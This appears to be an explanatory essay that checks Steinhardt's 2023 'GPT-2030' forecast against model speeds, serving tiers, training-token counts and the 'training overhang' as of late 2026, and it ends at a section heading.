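# Projections of 2030 language models made in 2023, and how they have held up through 2026

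## What was projected in 2023, and by what method

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its skill at coding, letter-writing and brainstorming surprised many people. That June, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, published *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, a forecast of large language models at the end of the decade. He wanted to be less surprised by future models, so he described a hypothetical one, GPT-2030, with the abilities and computing resources that the trends of 2023 implied. The name stands for any leading language model in 2030, from any company. He estimated how fast it would write, how many copies its owner could run, how quickly the copies could learn from one another and how long it could work without help.

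Steinhardt had reason to distrust intuition, including his own. In 2021 he commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on several benchmarks, or standard tests. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% by June 2022. Then Minerva, a Google model, raised the record from about 7% to 50%. In *AI Forecasting*, Steinhardt (2023) recalls that the forecasters had considered such results very unlikely, and that he and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

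### Tokens, training and FLOP

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Steinhardt counted a token as three quarters of an English word, though he suspected that real tokens represent less. The model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. To produce one token, a computer runs the text so far through all the layers of the network and gets a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Each run through the network is called a forward pass, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand forward passes.

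A training run produces the weights. Over weeks or months, thousands of chips process an enormous body of text, compare the model's predictions with the words that follow, and adjust the weights slightly each time. The developer can then load the same weights onto as many chips as it has, and each loaded set is a copy of the model.

Researchers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Steinhardt's central figure for a training run in 2030 was 10²⁸, more than 30,000 times as much. A forward pass takes far less computation. In a November 2023 follow-up, *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, he estimated that one took 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP for GPT-3 and around 10¹² for GPT-4, and he gave a median of 1.6 × 10¹³ for 2030.

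To compare the speed of models with that of people, he assumed that people think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute.

### Zeroth-order and first-order forecasting

Steinhardt argued that most people forecast AI without noticing it, by looking at the best current system and adding whatever improvements feel reasonable. He called this zeroth-order forecasting and said it underestimates progress in a fast-moving field. His alternative, first-order forecasting, is to measure how fast a quantity has been changing, extend that rate into the future, and then ask what might slow it down or speed it up.

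Suppose a quantity was 100 last year and is 150 today, and someone wants to forecast its value in five years. A zeroth-order forecast is 150 or slightly more. A first-order forecast that adds 50 every year gives 400, while one that assumes the quantity grows by half every year gives about 1,140. Both first-order forecasts use the same two numbers, so the forecaster has to decide whether growth is linear or exponential. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, the lecture notes for Steinhardt's course on forecasting, includes an example from the first weeks of the Covid pandemic, when this choice mattered. A straight line through the British case counts of late February 2020 predicted slow growth. A straight line through their logarithms, which assumes exponential growth, predicted many more cases by the middle of March and fitted what happened much better.

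The lecture notes present zeroth-order forecasting more favorably than the 2023 post did. A student who plans seven hours for an assignment, when the last three took between 12 and 16, would do better to assume that this one will take about as long as the others. Deportations from the United States numbered about 332,000 in 2016 and about 337,000 in 2018, so the 2016 figure was a good forecast for 2018. Even in AI, the method can help if people choose the right starting point. Steinhardt remarked in a footnote that many people amazed by ChatGPT would already have been impressed by text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had released earlier with a less friendly interface.

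First-order forecasts can fail because trends run into limits. Tesla's revenue grew about 50% a year from 2015 to 2020, and at that pace the company would make up more than half of the American economy by 2035. The computation used in the largest AI experiments grew about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2018. That could not continue for more than six or seven years without using up the world's hardware budget, and a later footnote in the lecture notes puts more recent growth nearer to twofold. Still, Steinhardt thought that people usually underestimate how long trends last. Anyone who extends a trend to 2030 therefore has to judge when it will slow, because the historical data do not show this.

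Readers of the 2023 post criticized the extrapolation both for predicting too much and for predicting too little. One critic on Twitter accepted that models would get faster and that companies would run many copies, but not that they would become superhuman. The critic cited experiments in which transformers, the type of network behind these models, learned shortcuts to multi-step problems instead of the general procedure, and doubted that more data or computation could fix this. Others replied that seven years was long enough to find better designs. A commenter under the post argued that if GPT-2030 would greatly speed up AI research, the models of 2027 should already speed it up somewhat, so the abilities Steinhardt expected in 2030 would arrive sooner. Extrapolating from past trends does not account for this feedback.

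The doubt about superhuman ability has held up poorly, at least in mathematics. By the summer of 2026, AI had proved dozens of esoteric theorems within weeks, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, an essay in the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The critic's narrower claim, that scale alone would not be enough, is harder to judge because developers also changed their training methods.

### The projected numbers

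Steinhardt gave medians for his main quantities. For two of them, he also gave a range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, which he thought had a 50% chance of containing the true value. He warned that these ranges were probably too narrow because he had worked out only the main line of development and had not allowed for "other" possibilities.

| Property of GPT-2030 | Projection | Range (25th–75th percentile) | Main basis |
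|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of one copy | 5 times human thinking speed | 0.5 to 20 times | Speeds measured in 2023, hardware trends, judgement |
| Speed at extra cost | 125 times human speed, at 5 times the price per FLOP | none given | Spreading one copy over more chips |
| Work that the training computation could pay for | 1.8 million human-years | 0.4 to 10 million | Trends in training computation and data |
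| Shared learning | 2,500 human-years per day | none given | About a million copies learning at once |
| Coding, hacking, mathematics | Superhuman | none given | Benchmark trends, public forecasts |
| New kinds of data | Possibly molecular structures, network traffic, machine code, astronomical images, brain scans | none given | Shortage of text, commercial demand |
| Work without outside help | Several human-equivalent days | none given | A "very rough" guess |
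| Building a scale-replica Ferrari unaided | 40% probability | does not apply | Judgement |

Only some of these rows test first-order forecasting. The figure of 1.8 million human-years comes closest to a pure test, because Steinhardt extrapolated it from published trends in computation and data. For speed, he spent more than ten hours on trends in model size and chip design and concluded mainly that he was very uncertain which would have the larger effect. He chose five times human speed partly because going faster would bring users little extra benefit. The autonomy figure is not based on any trend, so if it turns out right, that will reflect his judgment about the field more than the method.

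In the third row, a human-year means a year of thinking around the clock, or 8,760 hours, whereas a full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Steinhardt estimated that copies running at five times human speed could do 1.8 million human-years of work in 2.4 months. Matching that would take about 40 million people working ordinary office hours for the same 2.4 months, according to *How much is 1.8 million years of work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. For comparison, Germany's labour force is about 44 million. By the same conversion, 2,500 years of learning in a day is roughly a third of what all the world's PhD students learn in a day.

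### The limits Steinhardt set

Those comparisons hold only if an hour of a model's work is worth an hour of a person's, which Steinhardt did not expect to be true for every task. He asked readers to picture GPT-2030 as a "sped-up worker" rather than a sped-up human. Models are shaped by internet text rather than evolution, so their skills differ from people's. GPT-2030 would master some tasks that people find hard but fail at some that they find easy, however fast it worked.

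The time and money that experiments require were another limit. A model that reasons 125 times as fast as a chemist still has to wait for the reaction. Simulated workers need real-world data, which takes time and money to collect no matter how many copies are available.

Steinhardt gave most weight to autonomy. The models of 2023 could write a few thousand tokens of connected reasoning before they got stuck and their output got worse. He expected reliability to improve but remain limited, and guessed that GPT-2030 would run for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or redirect it. At five times human speed, a person would have to step in every few hours.

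He inferred from these limits that the model would have the largest effects on tasks that play to its strengths, need only data it can gather quickly, and either break down into reliable small steps or come with an automatic check on the result. Mathematics research meets all these conditions because it requires only thinking and writing, and proofs can be checked. Machine learning research partly meets them, and he pictured GPT-2030 running experiments and writing them up while graduate students chose the questions and judged the answers. This would give a student in 2030 the resources of a professor with several strong students in 2023. Hacking also meets the conditions because an attacker quickly learns whether an exploit works. He listed hacking and mass persuasion among the main dangers.

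### What Steinhardt has written about it since

Steinhardt corrected the post soon after publication, after Tom Davidson, a researcher who models the pace of AI progress, noticed that one passage combined high speed with too many copies without counting the extra computation this would need. In November 2023, Steinhardt called the forecast a "concrete (but very uncertain) picture" of the end of the decade in *Forecasting AI (Overview)*, and wrote in *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* that the listed properties were still roughly his median estimate. In the second essay he also imagined a stronger system, "GPT2030++", with human-level planning, decision-making and modelling of the world, to think through possible catastrophes. He expected such a system "in the medium-term future" but gave no year.

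Steinhardt has not graded the forecast on LessWrong, the forum where he republishes his essays as jsteinhardt. His posts there run to March 2025, and the later ones cover other work, including Transluce, an organisation he co-founded. He was still teaching the method in 2025, and his lecture slides *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* (Steinhardt, 2025) open with the same example of a student who leaves the homework too late.

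### Judging a forecast before it falls due

December 2026 is midway between June 2023 and June 2030. Some of Steinhardt's projections are thresholds that a model either has or has not crossed, so they can be checked before 2030. He expected GPT-2030 to prove well-posed theorems better than most professional mathematicians, and the models of 2026 already do. He also expected models to act through software tools. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* describes how, by 2025, coding agents (models that carry out many steps on their own) were making substantial changes to programs. Abilities like these rarely disappear, so crossing a threshold early confirms the projection. It also suggests that the forecaster was too cautious about the date.

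Checking a 2030 forecast in 2026 requires an estimate of where the quantity should be by then. Steinhardt guessed that the computation behind GPT-4 was enough for 130,000 human-years of work. To reach 1.8 million by mid-2030, that figure has to grow about 14-fold in seven years. At a steady proportional rate, it would grow by the square root of that, a factor of 3.7, in the first half of the period, reaching about 480,000 human-years in December 2026. Using the midpoint of the two figures, 965,000, would make on-track growth look too slow. The starting value is a guess, so the path is a rough guide.

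Speed is harder to extrapolate because it depends on what companies choose to sell. They can build a larger, slower model next year or charge more for a faster one. Speeds measured in 2026 are therefore good evidence of what is possible but weaker evidence of what will be typical in 2030.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, from early 2026, makes such a comparison for a whole forecast. *AI 2027* is a scenario, published in 2025, in which AI takes over its own development within about two years. The grading paper compares each dated prediction with what had happened and expresses the result as a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Averaging over categories, it puts overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging instead over the 15 individual predictions, 7 of which concerned computing power, would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The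 comparison was easier to make because *AI 2027* gave dates along the way. Steinhardt named only the endpoint, so any path to it is a reconstruction.

A newer forecast can also serve as a check on an older one before the outcome is known. In 2023, Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting* judged predictions for 2024 by comparing them with the latest estimates on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, because those had an extra year of information. The predictions came from a tournament for AI specialists and superforecasters, people with a strong record on general questions. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, would exceed a level that the superforecasters had given only a 5% chance of being exceeded. This strongly suggested that the superforecasters had been too pessimistic about progress, though the newer forecast could also have been wrong.

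In the same essay, Steinhardt checked whether his own forecasts for June 2023 had been right for the right reasons. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution on MATH and the 66th on MMLU, but he had forgotten that bigger models would also train on more data, and he noted that two questions are a small sample. GPT-2030 gives only two ranges, so its calibration is also hard to judge. Checking a forecast's inputs is more informative. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's review of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, quoted by a commenter under the *AI 2027* grading, Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation but assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year, when the true rate was about 200%. That error and a few smaller ones that happened to be in the same direction threw off the result.

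None of these methods works for the vaguest claims. Steinhardt wrote that GPT-2030 might have good intuitions about unfamiliar domains and form concepts that people lack, but he named no test for this. "Superhuman" hacking could mean better than a typical professional or better than the best team in the world. His mathematics prediction was far more exact. He gave a 50% chance that, on five randomly chosen theorems from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*, GPT-2030 would solve a larger share than the median mathematics faculty member at the University of California, San Diego, and would be quicker on those it solved. *2023 in AI predictions*, a list compiled for later checking, quotes the passage in full.

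Even a prediction that looks precise can be hard to judge later. *Hurtling through 2026* predicted in January that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By summer the prediction seemed to have clearly failed, but on a closer look the case was more ambiguous than the author had assumed.

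## How fast models write compared with human thought

Steinhardt expected a leading model in 2030 to write at five times the speed of human thought, or 2,500 tokens a minute by his estimate. The best models of late 2026 already write faster than that. It is unclear whether they also think faster than people, because there is little evidence on how fast people think.

### The human thinking rate

Steinhardt compared several rates at which people process language. Citing Rayner and Clifton (2009), he wrote that skilled readers read 250 to 350 words a minute and speakers produce 120 to 200. He put listening at about 400, because people can still follow speech at twice its normal rate or more. For thought, he used Korba's research on inner speech. People mostly think in flashes of words, and counting only those words ("elliptic" thought) gives 380 a minute. Expanding every flash into the full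 sentence it stands for ("extended" thought) gives about 4,200.

He settled on 380 because most of the numbers fell between 300 and 400. That agreement gives the estimate less support than it seems to, because reading and listening speeds measure how fast people take in language, which may have little to do with how fast they reason. Speaking speed is well outside that range. Only Korba's two figures describe thought, and they differ by a factor of 11.

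Elliptic thought runs at about 500 tokens a minute (8.3 a second), and extended thought at 5,600 (93 a second). If real text averages 1.5 or even 2 tokens per word, as Steinhardt suspected, the elliptic rate rises to 570 or 760 tokens a minute.

There is a case for the higher yardstick, because models write in full sentences and their text looks more like extended thought than like flashes of words. Steinhardt granted that models are wordy, that each of their words conveys less than a person's, and that training might never make them as terse as elliptic thought. But a model's output is often a finished product, such as working code or an argument with references, which nobody produces at 380 words a minute. These two objections would move the human rate in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either effect, so 500 tokens a minute is best treated as a conventional unit. The choice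 doesn't affect whether the forecast comes true, because Steinhardt defined the human rate as 500 tokens a minute, which makes five times that rate 42 tokens a second.

### What he measured in 2023

In early April 2023, Lev McKinney measured the speed of several models for the forecast. He asked each one to count up from 1 and timed how long it took to reach a set cutoff of between 100 and 1,900 tokens. Fitting a straight line to the times separated the fixed delay before a model starts from the time it takes per token. GPT-4 wrote 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly the human rate. GPT-3.5-turbo, the smaller model behind the free version of ChatGPT, wrote 1,641. By the week before the forecast's publication in June, GPT-4 had sped up to about 720 tokens a minute, or 1.4 times the human rate.

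McKinney also used a single chip to time Pythia, a family of open models that differ mainly in size. The smallest, with 70 million weights, wrote 31,809 tokens a minute, and the largest, with 12 billion, wrote 1,801. Across the family, a model k times larger was about k^0.6 times slower, so a tenfold increase in size made a model about four times slower.

Steinhardt's estimates for the computation in a forward pass imply that a 2030 model would be about 16 times as large as GPT-4. At that size, it would write about 93 tokens a minute if nothing else changed, so reaching the forecast 2,500 would take a 27-fold improvement from other sources. The sources he listed were better chips, splitting the work over more of them, and shortcuts such as letting the model stop early on easy tokens. Companies also had a commercial reason to make models write faster than people read.

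### Why a single copy is slow

A chip's arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how fast one copy of a model can write on it. For every token, the chip also has to move the model's weights from its memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Steinhardt's essay *How fast can we perform a forward pass*, which preceded the forecast, gives the example of a small network of 16 matrices (square tables of weights), each 4,096 by 4,096, on an Nvidia A100, a data-center chip from 2020. Reading the weights takes 330 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 1.6, so the chip uses 0.5% of its arithmetic capacity.

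The usual remedy is batching. The chip reads the weights once and applies them to many users' texts at the same time. With 256 texts, reading takes 350 microseconds and arithmetic 400, so the chip is fully busy. Each user waits slightly longer for a token, but the chip now produces 256 tokens in that time where it used to produce one. On a newer chip that reads 6.7 terabytes a second, the batch has to reach about 295 tokens before arithmetic becomes the limit, according to Finn, in *How fast can an LLM go?*

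To speed up a single copy of the model, which batching does not do, the operator splits each matrix into blocks and gives each block to a different chip. Steinhardt called this tiling. With four chips in a two-by-two grid, each chip reads and multiplies only a quarter of the matrix, so a layer that took 25 microseconds takes about 6. Tiling is limited because small blocks leave each chip with too little arithmetic for the data it must read and exchange. It also cannot shorten the sequence of layers, since each layer needs the result of the one before. A deeper network therefore takes longer to run, although a wider one can be spread over more chips without slowing down.

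He estimated that a cluster of A100s could run one forward pass of Chinchilla, a large Google DeepMind model, in about 0.7 milliseconds, or roughly 1,400 tokens a second. GPT-4 was then generating 8 tokens a second. For GPT-3, he expected tiling to give a 30-fold gain in speed over a single eight-chip machine, with only a small loss of throughput. Operators had not set up tiling because they did not need the extra speed enough.

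Newer chips have made this harder. The H100 has more than six times the arithmetic speed of its predecessor, the A100, but only one and a half times the memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its own memory. An H100 therefore needs larger blocks to use its full arithmetic speed, and each matrix can be split into fewer of them. By Steinhardt's formula, the serial speed available at full efficiency fell 12-fold from the A100 to the H100.

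### Trading throughput for speed

An operator can get even more speed by leaving the chips partly idle. Steinhardt's rule is that cutting throughput by a factor of k makes each copy of the model k² times faster.

Suppose each chip holds an m × m block and processes b tokens at once. It performs 2m²b operations and moves 2m² + 4mb bytes to and from memory. Dividing both m and b by k cuts the arithmetic by a factor of k³ but the data moved by only k². If arithmetic and data movement took equal time before, data movement now takes longer and determines the length of the step, which falls to 1/k² of what it was. The chip does 1/k³ of the arithmetic in 1/k² of the time, so it runs at 1/k of its capacity.

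With k = 5, a model that writes at 5 times human speed speeds up to 125 times, and total output falls to a fifth. The operator replaces 125 copies, which together wrote as much as 625 people think, with one copy that writes as much as 125 people think. Each token takes five times as much chip time. For GPT-2030, the rule turns 1.8 million human-years of work in 2.4 months into 360,000 human-years in three days.

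The rule stops working when memory and network delays, about 1 to 2 microseconds per multiplication, take up most of the time. A copy running at 125 times human speed has just under a millisecond for each token. Chinchilla needs 160 multiplications in a row per token, which leaves about 6 microseconds for each, so k = 5 looks feasible for a model of that depth. A model with twice as many layers would have about 3 microseconds for each, which is a slim margin over the delays.

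Steinhardt's treatment of attention, the step in which the model looks back over the earlier text, has held up less well. Each user's text is different, so the chip cannot share this reading across a batch. He could treat attention as minor in a typical context of 2,048 tokens, where the matrices took 6 to 12 times as much work, but leading models in 2026 accept up to a million tokens. He argued that if attention forces the chips down to 10% utilization anyway, the operator is already at k = 10 and might as well run the model faster, but this leaves less throughput to trade for further speed.

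### The speeds on sale in 2026

The table converts output speeds to multiples of the human rate. The November 2026 figures come from the *LLM Leaderboard* of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, and are for each model's highest effort setting.

| Model | Tokens per second | Multiple of elliptic thought (500 a minute) | Multiple of extended thought (5,600 a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
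| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, April 2023 | 27 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| *Median forecast for 2030* | *42* | *5* | *0.4* |
| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | 67 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, November 2026 | 70 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, November 2026 | 74 | 8.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | 89 | 10.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026 | 94 | 11.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast tier, August 2026 | up to 750 | 90 | 8 |
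| *Forecast for 2030 at extra cost* | *1,042* | *125* | *11* |

All five flagship models from November write faster than the median projection for 2030, and 8 to 11 times as fast as GPT-4 did when McKinney timed it. They have only just matched the speed of extended human thought.

Models are ahead of the forecast, but their lead is not secure. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8 Max, two strong Chinese models, wrote 30 and 38 tokens a second, which is below the median. The lead also depends on how speed is measured. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* now divides a model's tokens by the whole time of the request, including the wait before the first token. By that measure, GPT-6 Astra drops to between 45 and 49 tokens a second, a little under six times the human rate.

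How a company serves a model can affect its speed as much as the choice of model does. The team behind vLLM, a free program for running language models, reports running the open model DeepSeek V3.2 at 230 tokens a second, more than four times what most providers managed with the same weights. Some small models are faster still. Celeris-1 wrote 1,581 tokens a second, 190 times the human rate. The Pythia results show that using a weaker model was already a way to get more speed in 2023.

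In August 2026, OpenAI offered a limited group of customers an Ultrafast tier of GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, at up to 750 tokens a second (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). Cerebras (2026), the chipmaker whose hardware runs the tier, says it uses the same weights and numerical precision as the standard version. The top speed is 90 times the human rate, nearly three quarters of the 125 times that Steinhardt thought an owner could get in 2030 by paying extra.

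OpenAI put the speed at up to 14 times that of its standard tier, which implies that the standard tier writes about 54 tokens a second, or 6.4 times the human rate. That baseline may be low. LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which republishes Artificial Analysis data, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 83 to 91 tokens a second, and compared with those speeds the gain would be eight- or ninefold.

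### What extra speed costs

Ordinary fast tiers, which charge more per token to run the same model at a higher speed, offer a rough test of the k² rule. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced one for Claude Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times as fast. Simon Willison noted in *Claude* (2026) that it cost six times the normal price, or three times during an opening discount of about ten days. By the end of the year the premium had shrunk. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $80 per million output tokens in fast mode, compared with $40 normally, for up to 2.5 times the speed.

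The rule predicts a smaller premium than either. For a 2.5-fold gain in speed, k² = 2.5, so k is about 1.6 and each token should cost about 1.6 times as much to produce. By the same rule, a model should write four times as fast at twice the cost per token, and 36 times as fast at six times the cost.

The later price is roughly consistent with the rule, but this is weak support because the price also includes Anthropic's margin and may be set to ration scarce capacity. The premium fell from six times the standard price to two times in under a year while the advertised speed-up stayed the same, so either Anthropic got much better at serving the fast version or the first price had little to do with chip time. Anthropic also doubles the price of input tokens, even though, according to its *Fast mode* documentation, the gain is mostly in output speed and not in the wait for the first token. The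 documentation describes the method only as a faster configuration of the same model, which could mean tiling with smaller batches or something else.

Gwern, an independent writer on AI, lists other ways to get a faster answer: letting the model exit early, running several short trains of thought in parallel and keeping the best, and training the model to reason in fewer words. None of them follows the k² rule. OpenAI also sells a cheaper alternative to Ultrafast. *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises up to 2.5 times the standard speed for GPT-5.6 Sol and promises enterprise customers more than 80 tokens a second 99% of the time.

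Ultrafast reaches its speed in a different way, so it does not test the rule. Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into many chips and store the model's weights on separate memory chips. Cerebras keeps the wafer whole and spreads 44 gigabytes of memory across it, beside 900,000 small processors. Together the processors can read 21 petabytes a second from this memory, about 10,000 times the bandwidth of an A100. GPT-5.6 Sol does not fit on one wafer, so Cerebras places successive layers on successive wafers and passes only the intermediate results between them.

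Steinhardt's tiling splits every matrix across many chips, gaining speed but leaving some of their arithmetic capacity idle. Cerebras's wafer instead speeds up reading from memory. Steinhardt's formula also favors faster memory, since the time for a multiplication falls with the cube of memory bandwidth, but he applied it to Nvidia's chips, whose bandwidth was growing slowly. Cerebras argues that tiling across ordinary chips stops helping sooner than one might hope, because the chips must wait for one another after every layer and each added chip lengthens the wait, until adding more makes the model slower. The company has an obvious interest in this argument, but Steinhardt's essay also has a limit of this kind, and he assumed for simplicity that routing data between distant chips would not be a bottleneck.

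### Faster tokens and faster work

GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast tier writes up to 14 times as fast as its slower tier, but it speeds up whole tasks by less. Cerebras compared the two on GDPval, a set of professional tasks such as legal and financial documents, and found that Ultrafast completed them 5.6 times as fast at matched quality. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, it was 6.9 times as fast. Cerebras sells the product and chose the samples, so its figures are more likely to overstate the gains than understate them.

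The gap is easy to explain. An agent working on a document also runs code, opens files and waits for other programs, and a faster model does not speed these up. If writing became exactly 14 times as fast and everything else took as long as before, a 5.6-fold gain means that about 12% of the original time went on other things. After the speed-up, that same 12% accounts for nearly two thirds of the time that remains. Even a model that wrote instantly would have finished these tasks only about nine times as fast. For the exam questions, which involve less besides thinking, the other share comes to 8% and the ceiling is about 13. (If the true gain in token speed was nearer to nine than 14, both shares are smaller.)

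The same arithmetic applies to GPT-2030 at 125 times human speed. If it spent a tenth of its time at normal speed using tools and waiting, writing 25 times as fast would make the whole job about seven times as fast. How much these delays slow research depends on how long experiments take, which matters a great deal for the later scenarios of automated AI labs.

The number of tokens a model writes for a task matters at least as much as how fast it writes them. Current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and users can choose how much they reason. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 3.1 minutes per task at the lowest effort setting and 19.2 at the highest, with nearly the same token speed at both. The extra time raises the model's score on the company's combined index from 43 to 57. In the late November edition of the company's *LLM Leaderboard*, which includes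 the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 takes 41 minutes per task and scores 65, while GPT-6.2 Astra takes 14 minutes and scores 62. The company calculates these times by dividing a model's tokens by its speed, so they exclude the time spent running tools.

A model that writes more slowly can still finish a task sooner. According to LLMBase, GPT-6 Astra produces tokens more than a third slower than GPT-5.6 Sol. But in OpenAI's simulations of computer-use tasks, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol, and completed more of the tasks.

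## How many copies can run at once

A company that can afford to train a large model can also afford to run many copies of it, because training consists largely of running the model on an enormous amount of text. Steinhardt used this to estimate how many copies of GPT-2030 its owner could run. He called the ratio of training cost to running cost the "training overhang" and expressed it in human-years. A human-year is about 263 million tokens, at the human rate of 500 tokens a minute.

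### From GPT-3 to 1.8 million human-years

Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and one forward pass takes 3.5 × 10¹¹. The training compute would therefore have been enough for about 9 × 10¹¹ forward passes, each producing one token, or about 3,400 human-years of output.

Steinhardt combined two forecasts of the computation used to train a 2030 model. Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) had extrapolated the trend across more than 500 models to 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with a range from 5.1 × 10²⁶ to 3.0 × 10³⁰. Forecasters on Metaculus expected 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by January 2031. The geometric mean of the two central figures is about 10²⁸ FLOP, or 33,000 times the computation used to train GPT-3.

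The overhang grows much less than 33,000-fold, because a developer with more computation also builds a bigger model, which takes more computation to produce each token. According to the Chinchilla scaling law, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2022, the best use of extra training computation is to enlarge the model and its training text in equal proportion. With 100 times the computation, a developer should use 10 times the weights and 10 times the text. The overhang therefore grows with the square root of training computation. The square root of 33,000 is about 180, so the overhang rises from 3,400 human-years to about 620,000.

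OpenAI trained GPT-3 before anyone knew this rule, and under it the model was four times too large for its training compute. A model a quarter of the size needs a quarter of the compute to run, so Steinhardt multiplied his estimate by four and got 2.5 million.

Steinhardt then allowed for a shortage of text. Villalobos and colleagues (2022) expected developers to run out of high-quality writing, such as books and scientific papers, by 2026. If nothing could replace it, the overhang would grow only 8-fold by 2030 instead of 180-fold. But developers might also have models write new training material, which would take more compute per training step. In the method Steinhardt considered, a model writes 32 chains of reasoning for a question and learns from about five of them. This would raise growth to about 300-fold. He guessed 100-fold growth and gave the result as 1.8 million human-years.

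The last step is slightly off, because 3,400 times 100 times four is 1.36 million. Reaching 1.8 million would take about 130-fold growth instead of 100-fold, though the difference is small compared with his range of 0.4 to 10 million.

### The same projection in training tokens

A shorter calculation also gives the overhang. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. For each weight and token, two of the six operations are the multiplication and addition in the forward pass, and the other four are used to calculate how to adjust the weights. Running the trained model takes about 2N FLOP per token. Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D, so the computation used for training is enough to run a model of any size on three times as many tokens as it was trained on. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which gives the 9 × 10¹¹ passes above.

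The compute needed to train a model on 10,000 tokens could instead generate an hour of output at human speed. The projection of 1.8 million human-years therefore implies that someone will train a model on roughly 160 trillion tokens. The forecast can be checked against open models, whose developers often publish token counts. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, and Z.ai trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion. The last column of the table shows what the overhang would have been at each date if it had grown steadily from Steinhardt's guess for GPT-4 to his figure for 2030.

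| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | Overhang (human-years) | Steady path to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 0.3 | 3,400 | |
| GPT-4, 2023 (Steinhardt's guess) | 11 (implied) | 130,000 | 130,000 |
| Qwen3, April 2025 | 36 | 410,000 | 260,000 |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 15.5 | 180,000 | 280,000 |
| GLM-5, February 2026 | 28.5 | 330,000 | 350,000 |
| *GPT-2030* | *160* | *1.8 million* | *1.8 million* |

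The three open models fall on both sides of the projected path, about as good a match as could be expected at this stage. The leading American companies do not publish token counts, and theirs may be higher. The rule also leaves out reinforcement learning, which adds training compute without adding to D in the same way. An error in the other direction comes from 2N, which leaves out attention, so a model working on long documents uses more compute per token than the rule assumes.

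Steinhardt's pessimistic case for data, an 8-fold increase, has already proved too low. Even after the fourfold correction, it would have meant less than 10 trillion tokens in 2030. More text is available, though much of it is poor. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI's growth, estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, and 160 trillion tokens would be about a quarter of that.

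The square-root rule has held up less well than the token count. Developers now train fairly small models on far more text than the Chinchilla law recommends, because small models are cheaper to serve to millions of users. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, so its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of the 10²⁸ expected for 2030. Under the square-root rule, its overhang should be less than a fiftieth of GPT-2030's, but it is a tenth.

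### Why 2.4 months is too short

Steinhardt projected that the copies could do 1.8 million human-years of work in 2.4 months. He got 2.4 months by dividing a year by five, since each copy would run at five times human speed. Elsewhere in the same forecast, he assumed that the training run would last at most 1.2 years and concluded that the owner would have enough chips to run 1.5 million copies at human speed. Those chips would take 1.2 years to do that much work. Doing it in 2.4 months would take six times as many chips, enough to run 9 million copies at human speed.

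The overhang is an amount of computation, measured in FLOP. The number of chips determines how fast the owner can use it, in FLOP per second. Making each copy five times as fast does not change that rate, because each copy then takes up five times as much of the chips' capacity. The chips can run 300,000 fast copies instead of 1.5 million human-speed ones, and the fast copies together write no more than the slower ones did.

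The companion figure, 360,000 human-years of work in three days at 125 times human speed, is further off. Running copies that fast cuts total output to a fifth, so the same chips could support about 2,400 of them, which would do 2,400 human-years of work in three days. Reaching 360,000 would take 150 times as many chips.

The claim about 2.4 months is easier to defend. Steinhardt used 1.2 years as an upper limit, and a shorter training run implies more chips. If the run took 2.4 months, the same chips could do the 1.8 million human-years of work in another 2.4 months. Developers also have far more chips than they would need to repeat an old training run. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), the largest data center in December 2025 could do more than 20 such runs a month, and Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should be able to do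 over 225 a month by the end of 2027. At Steinhardt's 130,000 human-years per run, 20 runs a month equals about 31 million human-speed copies of GPT-4 in one data center. This is an upper estimate, because chips usually do less arithmetic per second when generating text than when training.

### Training runs in 2026 and in 2030

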